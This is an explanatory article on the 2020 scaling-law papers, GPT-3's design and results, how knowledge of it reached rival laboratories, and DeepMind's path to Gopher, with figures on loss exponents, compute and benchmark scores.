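# GPT-3, scaling laws and the spread of large language models to OpenAI's rivals

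## What the scaling-law papers of 2020 showed

In 2020 the AI company OpenAI published papers showing that language models improve predictably with size, data and computing power. It then introduced GPT-3, a model far larger than earlier published models of its kind. A common claim is that these results persuaded Google, its sister laboratory DeepMind, Chinese laboratories and investors to build or fund large language models sooner than they otherwise would have. This would be a demonstration effect, meaning that a published result changed what others built or funded by showing them that an approach works.

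A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training repeatedly changes them slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size, and a *large* language model has billions of them.

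Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over text not used in its training. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3. No model can reach zero, because human writing is not fully predictable.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained once on 23 billion tokens needs about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Researchers often use a larger unit, the petaflop-day, which equals 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so this training run takes about 2.4 petaflop-days.

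That rule assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. A sparse model, or mixture of experts, uses only some of them. A sparse model with a trillion parameters that uses a tenth of them on each token does about as much arithmetic as a dense model with 100 billion, so their parameter counts are not comparable. For this reason, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) left sparse models out of its count of models that had reached GPT-3's scale.

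### Three power laws

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported how loss depends on model size, data and compute. They worked mainly with transformers, the network design that Google researchers had introduced in 2017 and that nearly all large language models use. Their training text, WebText2, held 20.3 million web pages that people had linked to on Reddit and that other users had approved of, about 23 billion tokens in all. The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion. The training sets ran from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion. (Kaplan and colleagues left out of the count the parameters that merely encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens, because the trends came out cleaner without them.)

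Whichever of the three quantities was the scarce one, the loss fell along a power law. In a power law, multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by the same other factor, wherever one starts; on a graph with logarithmic axes the points fall on a straight line. For a model with *N* parameters and as much data as it can use, the fitted formula is

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

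and the formulas for data and compute have the same shape with other constants. The exponent sets how steeply the loss falls.

| What is scarce | Exponent | Loss after doubling it | Loss after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | × 0.95 | × 0.84 |
| Training data, in tokens | 0.095 | × 0.94 | × 0.80 |
| Training compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | × 0.97 | × 0.89 |

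In the row for parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.30 at 1.5 billion parameters, which corresponds to a typical probability of one in ten for the right token. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, and brings it to 1.93, roughly one in seven. Another tenfold increase, to 150 billion parameters, would bring it to 1.62, or one in five. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by slightly less than the one before. Compute has the smallest exponent of the three because additional compute has to cover both a larger model and more data. The returns diminish steeply, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged, but their regularity struck readers. The trend for parameters held over six orders of magnitude, and the researchers saw no bend at the upper end.

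The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model with a comparable number of parameters. This meant that a developer could improve a model by spending more, without first inventing a better design. The type of network still mattered. The LSTM, an older kind, matched the transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a model has to take more of the preceding text into account.

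The evidence for the three laws is uneven. The data law covers a little over two orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues fitted it with a single model of about 700 million parameters. They also had no theory to explain any of the curves, and they wrote that without one it is difficult to tell when to trust the curves.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models," published in January 2020, also identified a point at which its own laws contradict each other. Far beyond the range of the experiments, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law permits. The paper put this point near 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and concluded that the laws must fail there or earlier. The straight-line trend was still only a forecast for larger models, and GPT-3, with more than a hundred times the parameters of the largest model in the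 study, would be its first severe test.

### How to divide a budget

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues firmly favored the large model. In their fits, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the amount of data as compute to the power 0.27, so with ten times the compute, the best model is about five times as large and trained on about twice the data. The number of successive training steps should barely grow, because the extra text can go into larger batches that many chips process in parallel.

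"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended stopping training early, whereas developers usually trained a model until its loss had nearly stopped falling. The paper estimated that a developer could reach the same loss with 65% less compute by training a model 2.7 times as large and stopping while its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

This advice is compatible with the table above, even though data has the larger exponent there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which restates the laws, explains that larger models learn faster: they have a lower loss after the same number of tokens, and they need fewer tokens and fewer steps to reach any given loss. The exponents for parameters and data describe what happens when one of the two is unlimited. On a limited budget neither is, and the faster learning of larger models matters more than the difference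 in exponents.

Near the end of their 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues wrote, "Big models may be more important than big data." A laboratory that followed this advice had a reason to spend most of any new money on adding parameters, and *Agentic Large Language Models* traces the development of models as large as GPT-3 to that recommendation. DeepMind revised the advice in 2022 with a model named Chinchilla, after finding that data should grow about as fast as model size.

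### Why a smooth curve matters to whoever approves the spending

A scaling law gives a research team evidence to offer when it asks its company for several million dollars to train one model. The team can train a series of small models cheaply, fit a line through their losses, and use it to estimate how well the expensive model should perform and how much compute it will take. Ganguli and colleagues called this "de-risking". They argued that most speculative research asks for an open-ended sum in return for an uncertain result, whereas here a predictable amount buys a relatively predictable improvement, which "may help to justify it within large institutions".

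Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time of these papers, made the same point in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Calcalist reported him as saying that companies love the recipe because it "gives you a very low-risk way of investing your resources". According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he dated an "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years, with an age of research before and after it.

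Both statements come from interested parties. Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the OpenAI paper of January 2020 and the 2022 paper with Ganguli, and by 2022 they worked at Anthropic, which was training its own large language models. They knew first-hand how to argue for a budget of this kind, but they had less evidence of what persuaded managers at Google or in Beijing.

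The curve does not predict when a model will gain a particular skill. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a skill such as adding two numbers affects only a tiny share of the tokens, so it can appear suddenly while the average falls smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to forecasting, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. One of their examples was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time, and the full 175-billion-parameter model reached 80%. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge and language understanding, where guessing yields 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. A set of Google models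 that write computer programs had barely improved over a hundredfold increase in size, but between 68 billion and 138 billion parameters the share of correct programs rose from 6% to 13%.

Kaplan and colleagues listed as an open question whether lower loss would bring better performance on useful tasks, and they warned that smooth improvement might hide qualitative changes, borrowing the phrase "more is different". An executive who accepted the paper's findings in early 2020 could therefore predict roughly what loss a given budget would achieve, but not what customers might pay for. This is one reason to think the scaling laws alone would persuade fewer people than a working model whose abilities anyone could see.

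Some people drew a much larger conclusion from the curves, known as the scaling hypothesis, which is the view that making known kinds of neural network much larger is enough, or nearly enough, for general intelligence. Its best-known statement is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen wrote in response to GPT-3. Branwen traced the idea to early neural network researchers and to forecasts that the roboticist Hans Moravec had made decades before from the falling price of computing. The hypothesis goes well beyond the scaling laws, since one can accept that loss falls as a power law and still doubt that a good enough text predictor would be generally intelligent. A company can also find a large language model worth its cost without taking a position on the hypothesis.

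Gwern also admits in his essay that, even after reading the scaling papers, he had concluded from the other large models of the time that the curve was starting to flatten and that growth beyond about 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3 changed his mind. Since the papers alone had not persuaded a sympathetic reader, less sympathetic ones probably needed to see GPT-3 too.

### Images, video and mathematics

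By October 2020, five months after GPT-3, OpenAI had extended the laws beyond text. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers to predict images pixel by pixel, short videos, images paired with captions, and the answers to mathematics problems that a program generated. They made only small changes to the network from one domain to the next. In each they found the same pattern, with one addition to the formula:

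L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here *x* is the number of parameters or the amount of compute, and the constant L∞ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because the data are partly random. The rest of the loss fell as a power law. As compute increased, it fell faster in the new domains than in language, with exponents of 0.10 for images of 32 by 32 pixels, 0.14 for video and 0.17 for mathematics problems harder than those in training, compared with 0.048 for text. L∞ could not be determined for language, even with data from the largest models.

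"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" found that the ideal model size for a given compute budget grew as compute to a power of about 0.7 in every domain, close to the figure for text. The researchers had not expected this relationship to depend so little on the kind of data. The contradiction between the compute law and the data law appeared again with images, and they wrote that the proper balance between model size and data might eventually change.

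"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" reported two experiments that bear on whether lower loss makes a model more useful. In the first, models trained to generate small images were retrained to name the object in a picture. Accuracy kept improving with size even among models whose loss was already close to the lowest possible, which suggests that the last small gains in prediction carried a good deal of useful information. The second experiment, on mathematics, was less encouraging. Larger models solved more of the problems that were harder than any in training, but only to the extent that they had also done better on the training problems. Small and large models with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems, so size alone did not improve generalisation.

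OpenAI's October paper extended the scaling laws beyond text, but it tested them on limited data, with images at most 64 pixels a side and about 100 hours of video. Even so, companies that worked mainly on vision or speech could no longer dismiss the laws on the grounds that they might apply only to text. The paper also states that work on GPT-3 "was partially motivated by neural scaling laws".

### What Baidu had found in 2017

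*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported such power laws more than two years before the 2020 papers, though readers who met the laws in 2020 often took them for a new discovery. The team, all from the research arm of the Chinese search company Baidu, found the laws in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They trained leading models in each field on repeatedly doubled amounts of data and, for each amount, searched for the model size that made the fewest errors. The work used roughly 50 years of processor time.

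Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that error fell as a power of the amount of data in every field they tested. For models that predict words, the exponent was about 0.066, so ten times the data multiplied the loss by 0.86. Two quite different network designs gave almost exactly the same slope, and better designs shifted the whole line down without making it steeper. They wrote that a company could use the curves to decide whether to collect more data, work out how much computing a target accuracy would require, and plan its machines accordingly. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used these curves to calculate how much data each field would need to reach a desired error rate, and found that language would need the most.

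Baidu and OpenAI disagreed about how quickly model size should grow with the amount of training data, the point on which the most money depended. In the Baidu experiments, the best word-prediction model for ten times the text was only about five times as large. On Kaplan and colleagues' fit, ten times the text would support a model more than twenty times as large before it began merely to memorise. Kaplan and colleagues noted the difference in their survey of earlier work. The two groups had used different networks, and Baidu's 2017 comparison included no transformers.

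OpenAI added the transformer, a far wider range of model sizes, compute as a quantity to be optimised, and a recipe for dividing it. Other researchers were also studying how error depends on model size and data together. Kaplan and colleagues credited very recent work by another group with a similar formula, and *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) describes research of this kind, which predicted error from both quantities across many vision and language datasets. Heewoo Jun co-wrote both Baidu's 2017 paper and OpenAI's October paper. Dario Amodei, who guided the January paper, had earlier led a Baidu speech-recognition paper that Hestness and colleagues cite for its own power-law gains from data.

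### What would count as a demonstration effect

The timing of rival models is the easiest evidence of GPT-3's influence to collect, but also the weakest. Ganguli and colleagues charted public announcements of dense language models with 100 to 530 billion parameters and found a spike about a year after GPT-3, including models from China, South Korea, Israel, Britain and the United States. They took it as a sign that the economic and prestige incentives were strong. OpenAI's example may have caused the spike, but cheaper chips or the transformer, which all these companies had been free to use since 2017, could also have caused it. The outcome did not look inevitable in 2020. Gwern, despite his enthusiasm, thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy over GPT-3, let alone start an arms race.

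A claim that any one rival was reacting to these results therefore has to pass three tests. The first is that the rival changed its plans after the result appeared. Checking this requires some record of its earlier plans, such as the size of its models, its budget, and the projects its staff had proposed and its managers had refused. A large model announced in 2021 doesn't prove a change of plan, because its developers may have begun work before GPT-3 appeared. It also helps to know which result the rival was reacting to, since a team that changed course in February 2020 had seen the scaling laws but not GPT-3.

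The second test is testimony from the people who made the decision. A citation of Kaplan and colleagues in a technical report shows that the engineers had read the paper, but not that it led anyone to approve the spending. Evidence for that has to come from whoever approved it, or at least from someone who was present. Such accounts call for some caution. A rival company has reason to present its model as the product of its own research, former OpenAI staff have reason to remember their work as the turning point, and anyone speaking after the success of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, is speaking with hindsight.

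Last, no earlier cause should have been sufficient by itself. If a laboratory had already committed the chips and staff to a model of GPT-3's size before May 2020, OpenAI's example can at most have sped up the work. Baidu is harder to judge. Its researchers published power laws in December 2017 showing that error falls predictably, along with advice on how to plan around them, but the company's first entry on Ganguli and colleagues' chart, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, dates from December 2021. That knowledge was evidently not enough by itself. GPT-3's example may have been what was missing, but in those four years transformers had also displaced the older networks and large-scale training had become more familiar, and either change might have been enough.

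## GPT-3 and how its results reached other laboratories

With GPT-3, OpenAI tested the scaling laws on a model far larger than those it had used to measure them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) described GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest earlier one, Microsoft's Turing-NLG. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model from 2019, had taken about a tenth as much computation.

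Brown and colleagues reused the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model of 2019, with a small change to how some layers relate distant tokens to one another. Most of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of it down to 570 gigabytes by favouring documents that resembled good reference collections, then removed near-duplicates and added books, Wikipedia and an enlarged WebText. It sampled the better sources more often, so the training run went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

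OpenAI followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice to favour a larger model over more training data when dividing its compute budget. GPT-3 trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with about ninety for T5.

Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, each on the same 300 billion tokens. The loss followed the power law over another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight deviation at the high end. Because all eight models shared a design and training text, readers could attribute the differences between them to size.

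### Doing a task from examples in the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually prepared a language model for a particular job by fine-tuning it. After the general training they trained it further on thousands of worked examples of that one job, sometimes hundreds of thousands. In few-shot learning, the user puts a few examples into the prompt instead, which is the text the model has to continue. One of the illustrations for GPT-3 runs roughly like this:

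> Translate English to French:
> sea otter => loutre de mer
> cheese =>

The most likely continuation is *fromage*, so a model that predicts text well enough will translate the word. The model's parameters do not change, and a different prompt can give it a different task. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens it could process at once. This was attractive to companies because one model could do many jobs without a new set of labelled data for each.

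The table gives the percentage score for four of the eight models, always with examples in the prompt.

| Task | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 2.0 | 4.5 | 55.5 | 100 |
| Word analogies from the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 30.5 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 65.2 |
| SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks (average) | 50.2 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 73.2 |
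| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Guessing would score 20% on the analogies, and college applicants had averaged 57%. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found only 17, so memorization alone did not explain GPT-3's arithmetic. On SuperGLUE's official test, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, scored 69.0, but the best fine-tuned system reached 89.0. GPT-3 was therefore not the best tool for most of these tasks, but people were impressed by how close it came without task-specific training.

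Size did not help with everything. None of the models could reverse the letters of a word, probably in part because a token usually covers most of a word, so the letters are not separate items in the input. GPT-3 also did badly at comparing two sentences. It scored 49.4%, no better than chance, when asked whether a word had the same meaning in both, and rewording the prompt did not help. On a hard test of whether one statement follows from another, the smaller versions all stayed near the 33% expected from guessing, and the full model scored only 36.8% in the first of the test's three rounds.

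GPT-3's result on LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage, was relevant to a debate among researchers about whether to keep scaling up. Another group had noticed that one record-holding model was twice the size of the previous one but scored only 1.5 points higher on the test, and had concluded that adding more hardware and data was not the way forward. GPT-3 raised the record from 68% to 76% without examples, and to 86% with them. More than half of the gain came from the examples, though they helped only the larger models and lowered the smallest model's score. A fault in OpenAI's filter had let some test material into the training text, and retraining the model to fix this would have cost too much. On the LAMBADA passages that had not leaked, GPT-3 still scored 86%.

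Brown and colleagues also reported a result that people with no interest in benchmarks could understand. They asked about 80 Americans per model to distinguish between short news articles written by people and by the model. Participants were right 76% of the time for the smallest model and 52% for GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%.

### The decision to build it at that size

According to the paper's list of contributions, Dario Amodei designed and led the research, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had predicted that a giant language model would keep improving. The journalist Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Microsoft, as part of its investment in OpenAI, was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100s, then the most powerful chips for training neural networks. According to Hao, Amodei wanted to lengthen OpenAI's lead over other developers and proposed using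 all 10,000 chips at once on a single language model.

To many people the idea seemed absurd. Until then, Hao writes, a model counted as large-scale if its developers had used a few dozen chips, and doctoral students at MIT and Stanford thought ten a luxury. Many OpenAI researchers doubted that the plan would work at all. Some argued for growing the models in smaller steps, which they thought more scientific and easier to predict. Amodei would not give way, and he had the leadership behind him. Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling transformers, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to take the biggest swing possible. (Brown and colleagues mention only "part of" a Microsoft cluster, so the final run may have used fewer chips than Amodei had asked for.)

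Many of the doubters inside OpenAI thought scaling was a poor bet even though their colleagues were drawing the scaling curves. A manager at another company, who could read about the curves only from January 2020, had even less reason to spend millions of dollars on scaling. However, Hao's sources were speaking with hindsight and may have overstated the opposition.

### From a private model to a public one

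OpenAI had GPT-3 for some months before outsiders could read about it. Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of large language models for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, guesses that training ended in October 2019. He allows about three months for testing and writing, then a delay of roughly four months before the paper came out in May 2020. Other dates fit this rough estimate. The web text in the training set stops in 2019, and the news stories in the experiment with human readers date from early 2020. If Cottier is right, OpenAI already knew how a model of this size performed when it published the scaling laws in January 2020, while everyone else had only a forecast.

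OpenAI deliberately delayed publishing the GPT-3 paper. Toby Shevlane interviewed an OpenAI employee, whom he calls Cameron, for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share work they consider risky. "GPT-3 existed for a long time before the paper came out," Cameron told him. "We delayed the paper." OpenAI did so out of concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad abilities of a human mind. Many people with that concern feared that AI would become powerful before anyone knew how to make it safe.

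The same concern shaped the writing. Cameron said that OpenAI had thought it responsible to "release just a really big, dull paper", and had filled it with graphs and analysis from several disciplines. The paper gives little prominence to samples of GPT-3's writing, although they are the easiest way to see its abilities, and it discusses the model's weaknesses at length. OpenAI had introduced GPT-2 with a blog post and briefed journalists beforehand, but it published no blog post for GPT-3, and the researchers announced the paper on Twitter themselves.

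Meanwhile, another part of the company was preparing to sell access. Around January 2020, some researchers had proposed an internal service that would let colleagues try OpenAI's larger models, because each new group of users discovered something about them. People soon thought the service might be good enough to sell, and after Microsoft invested a billion dollars in 2019, OpenAI had some incentive to show it could earn money. In June 2020 it opened a trial version to outside customers as an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's software sends a prompt to GPT-3, which runs on OpenAI's machines and returns a continuation. The parameters stay with OpenAI, which can monitor how customers use the model and cut off those who break its rules.

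OpenAI had written a dull paper to avoid hype, but the product it then sold set off hype in July, when early users drew wide attention by posting their experiments on Twitter. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July. They rose from almost none at the start to about 900 every three hours around 20 July, not counting retweets. The most popular ones he found showed GPT-3 writing working software. Google searches for the name peaked in the week of 19 to 25 July, nearly two months after the paper. Even *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey of the field from Stanford University, dates the unveiling of GPT-3 to July 2020.

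### What a rival could learn, and from whom

Other companies could learn about GPT-3 from the paper, the API, the publicity and former OpenAI employees. These sources reached different people, and a rival might have learned different things from each.

Specialists could read the GPT-3 paper from May onward. It gave the number of layers, the batch sizes and learning rates, the mixture of training texts and the total compute, which was enough for a competent team to estimate what its own model would cost. It also compared models of eight sizes. It did not include the software that split one model across many chips. Cottier notes that OpenAI neither published nor explained these tools, and that other developers had to spend time filling the gap.

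With the API, customers could try GPT-3 on their own problems. The results were better evidence of its usefulness than a benchmark, and an engineer could show them to a sceptical manager in a few minutes. But customers could not learn from the API alone how OpenAI had made the model. OpenAI had mostly enlarged an old invention, though someone who saw only the answers could have thought they came from a new one.

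Publicity carried the least technical information but reached the most people, including executives and investors who would never read a 75-page paper. Shevlane found that GPT-3 made up a larger share of Google searches in China than in any other country, though he warns that the few people who use Google there are not typical of the population. Counts of searches and tweets measure general interest, so they can't be used to determine whether researchers at Google or DeepMind read the paper in its first week. Those researchers had little need of Twitter to hear about it.

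Staff who changed employers may have been the first to carry OpenAI's work to other laboratories, but they left the least evidence. Geoffrey Irving, for example, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, seven months before the GPT-3 paper appeared. Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, the first two names on it, later helped to found Anthropic. Such people knew the engineering that the paper left out and could vouch for results that outsiders might doubt. A laboratory that changed its plans on their advice was responding to OpenAI's work but not to a published result, so the demonstration effect, as defined here, does not include such cases.

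Dates can sometimes separate these influences. A laboratory that changed course in June 2020 was probably responding to the paper rather than to the demonstrations on Twitter. From late July onward all four influences were present, and only the people involved can say which ones mattered.

### The argument that the paper was the risky part

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's parameters partly to prevent misuse, such as the mass production of false news. Shevlane explains that training such a model costs millions of dollars, so most people who might abuse it cannot build their own and have to go through a company that can refuse them. He does not know how many people at OpenAI saw it this way, and says the plan may have begun as a commercial one, with protection against misuse as an added benefit. Withholding the parameters worked better as protection than the gradual release of GPT-2, which others had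 copied and put online within four to seven months. When Shevlane was writing in February 2022, nobody had released an open copy of GPT-3.

The plan was based on the assumption that the paper revealed little, because the methods were already known. Shevlane also reports that some researchers who worried about advanced AI disagreed. They thought OpenAI had guarded the wrong thing. The valuable secret, in their view, was that training a very large model with very large amounts of compute and data produces impressive abilities, and OpenAI had published it in the paper. They expected other developers to move faster, which would leave the world less time to prepare.

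Connor Leahy, a researcher who had tried to reproduce GPT-2, made this point forcefully to Shevlane. He said that before GPT-3, people had widely considered scaling "a very silly thing to do", unworthy of real researchers, and that this prejudice had usefully slowed progress until OpenAI "torched all of that". He called the publication "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever". Leahy did not favour secrecy in general, since he later worked on an open model of the same kind with the volunteer group EleutherAI. His remark is useful as testimony about what researchers believed before May 2020.

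A comparison in Shevlane's thesis shows what researchers with that prejudice had to lose. QANTA, a 2014 system that answered quiz questions and won an award at a leading conference, had five authors from a few universities. They chose their training questions carefully and wrote a special procedure that arranged the words of each sentence into a tree. GPT-3 had 31 authors, a training set more than 20,000 times as large, and nothing made specially for quizzes, yet on one standard set of trivia questions it matched or beat systems fine-tuned for the task. This result was unwelcome to researchers whose skill lay in devising procedures like QANTA's, and they could easily have dismissed it without a demonstration.

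*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), by Alex Tamkin and colleagues, summarises a discussion among researchers and gives some evidence of how experts reacted to GPT-3. The participants found it remarkable that such abilities came just from a larger model and more data, and several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. Both points concern scale, and an outsider needed the GPT-3 paper to be sure of them.

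OpenAI published its results and withheld the model. This policy made sense as a protection against misuse, but it could do almost nothing to slow a well-funded competitor. A spammer without millions of dollars for chips could not use the paper to build his own model. Google and DeepMind had the chips and engineers to do so, and didn't need OpenAI's parameters. It was far more useful to them to know that the money would not be wasted.

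The critics have a weaker case that the GPT-3 paper gave away a secret, because much of what it showed was already public. Kaplan and colleagues had published the scaling curves four months earlier, and Hestness and colleagues had published similar ones in 2017. The computer scientist Richard Sutton had argued in a well-known essay of March 2019, which Shevlane quotes, that general methods that take advantage of more computing win in the long run. GPT-3 added proof at a scale that nobody else had paid for. OpenAI probably could not have kept that proof to itself while selling the product. If it had opened the API without publishing the paper, the demonstrations of July 2020 would still have shown competitors that such a model was possible, and they might have learned how to build one from a few conversations with former staff.

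Cameron answered the charge by saying that OpenAI had done what it could. Delaying the paper "was one of the things we could do for AGI stuff", he said, "but it's months, it doesn't really count". He also described the strain of waiting, because it would be very damaging if another group published first. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody else would have built such a model for years. At least one person at OpenAI thought a competing paper likely enough to worry about, even if he could not know how close the others were. On Cottier's estimate, the delay held rivals back by about four months if they began work only when they read about GPT-3, but it may not have slowed them at all if they were already working on similar models.

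## DeepMind: Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind had people working on larger language models before the GPT-3 paper appeared, even though its chief executive doubted that a machine could become intelligent by reading. The London laboratory was already known for AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and would merge it with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023. DeepMind had Google's chips and some of the field's strongest researchers, so a lack of money or skill does not explain why OpenAI built a model like GPT-3 first.

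### Why DeepMind did not build it first

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and head, explained his doubts to the writer Sebastian Mallaby for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of the company excerpted in UX Magazine. One concerned the grounding problem, which is how a system that handles only symbols can connect them to the things they stand for. A 1990s program might contain the statement that a dog has legs, but it could not match the word "legs" to the legs in a picture. Hassabis thought a machine would have to act in the world, as a robot or inside a simulated game, before it could understand something like weight. DeepMind's original business plan had listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among the field's mistaken but influential hypotheses.

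Hassabis had also assumed that human behaviour was almost infinitely varied, so that even the roughly 14 trillion words on the internet would capture very little of it. He now thinks that a few trillion tokens cover most of what people do, and that language is more grounded than he had supposed, partly because the people who test the models and give them feedback have experienced the world themselves.

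Hassabis was speaking after the success of ChatGPT, and hindsight may have made his reasons seem clearer than they were. However, he was admitting a mistake, which the head of a rival company has little reason to invent, and the business plan shows that he already held this view when he founded DeepMind. His doubts explain why he did not expect general intelligence to come from a language model, but they are not evidence that he refused a request for a model of GPT-3's size in 2019.

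*Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay by a former DeepMind employee, puts more weight on how the company chose its projects. A team working on Go or protein folding could show that it had solved the problem. GPT-3 had no such target, and nobody knew beforehand how long OpenAI would have to train it to get a meaningful result. DeepMind also valued papers in elite academic venues, where reviewers often dismiss a large system as "just engineering". The essayist thinks such an organisation was very unlikely to spend heavily on a project with no clear route into *Nature* or *Science*. OpenAI had fewer conventional academics on the GPT-3 team, and it had something to prove because many people in 2019 thought the company lacked focus. Mallaby similarly writes that Hassabis and his DeepMind colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force.

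The essay, too, was written after ChatGPT, and it offers a theory of the organisation, not an account of a meeting where someone rejected the idea. DeepMind's later conduct fits the theory fairly well. Kahn (2021), in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*, reported for *Fortune* that DeepMind had done far less work on language than OpenAI, Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu or Google itself, and that it had no plans to sell its new model, which was larger than GPT-3. DeepMind had built the model without accepting the scaling hypothesis. Oriol Vinyals, one of the researchers, told Kahn that DeepMind did not think language or scale "is the only way to go" and treated them as part of a broader portfolio.

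### The work that Irving joined

The most direct account of how the project began comes from Geoffrey Irving, the safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Ben Cottier that the people who worked on Gopher, DeepMind's first very large language model (LLM), "had already started LLM scaleup" soon after he joined, and that "GPT-3 did add an organizational push". Irving said their purpose was alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want.

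Some alignment research depends on capable language models. A person can't easily check the work of a system that knows more than they do. One proposal, which Irving co-wrote in 2018, has two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. Others break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. All of these require a model that can follow a human argument, and in 2019 the available models were too weak for much of this work.

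*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021), the paper that introduced Gopher, supports Irving on this point. It describes language models as a tool for developing safe AI and calls this "a central motivation of our work". The statement predates ChatGPT by almost a year, which makes it better evidence than most recollections. But it isn't independent of Irving, who is listed first among the contributors to the paper's discussion section.

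Karen Hao gives a somewhat different account in *Empire of AI*. She reports that Irving brought a memo with him to DeepMind, and that GPT-3 then led DeepMind to give the language-model work more resources. She places his arrival near the launch of OpenAI's API in June 2020, eight months after the date Irving gives. On Hao's dating, a scale-up that began soon after he arrived would have begun after the GPT-3 paper, so DeepMind could have been reacting to OpenAI from the start. Irving is probably the more reliable source on when he changed jobs. In both accounts, the work had support inside DeepMind and gained more because of GPT-3.

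### What DeepMind built

DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours, or about 38 days, in November and December 2020, starting some five months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. It did not announce the model until 8 December 2021, about a year after training it.

Gopher is a dense model with 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Rae and colleagues used the design of GPT-2 with two modifications, and they trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens with a window of 2,048 tokens, both the same as for GPT-3. The text came from MassiveText, a 10.5-terabyte collection of web pages, books, news and computer code that the team had assembled. Training used only about an eighth of it. Books made up 27% of Gopher's training text, compared with 16% for GPT-3.

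The hardest part of training Gopher was fitting it into memory. Its parameters and the running averages that guide their adjustment took up 2.5 terabytes, while each processor core had 16 gigabytes. Without access to the tools OpenAI had not released, DeepMind spread the model over 4,096 of Google's TPU chips. To save memory, it also discarded intermediate results and recomputed them when needed, which took 17% of the chips' time.

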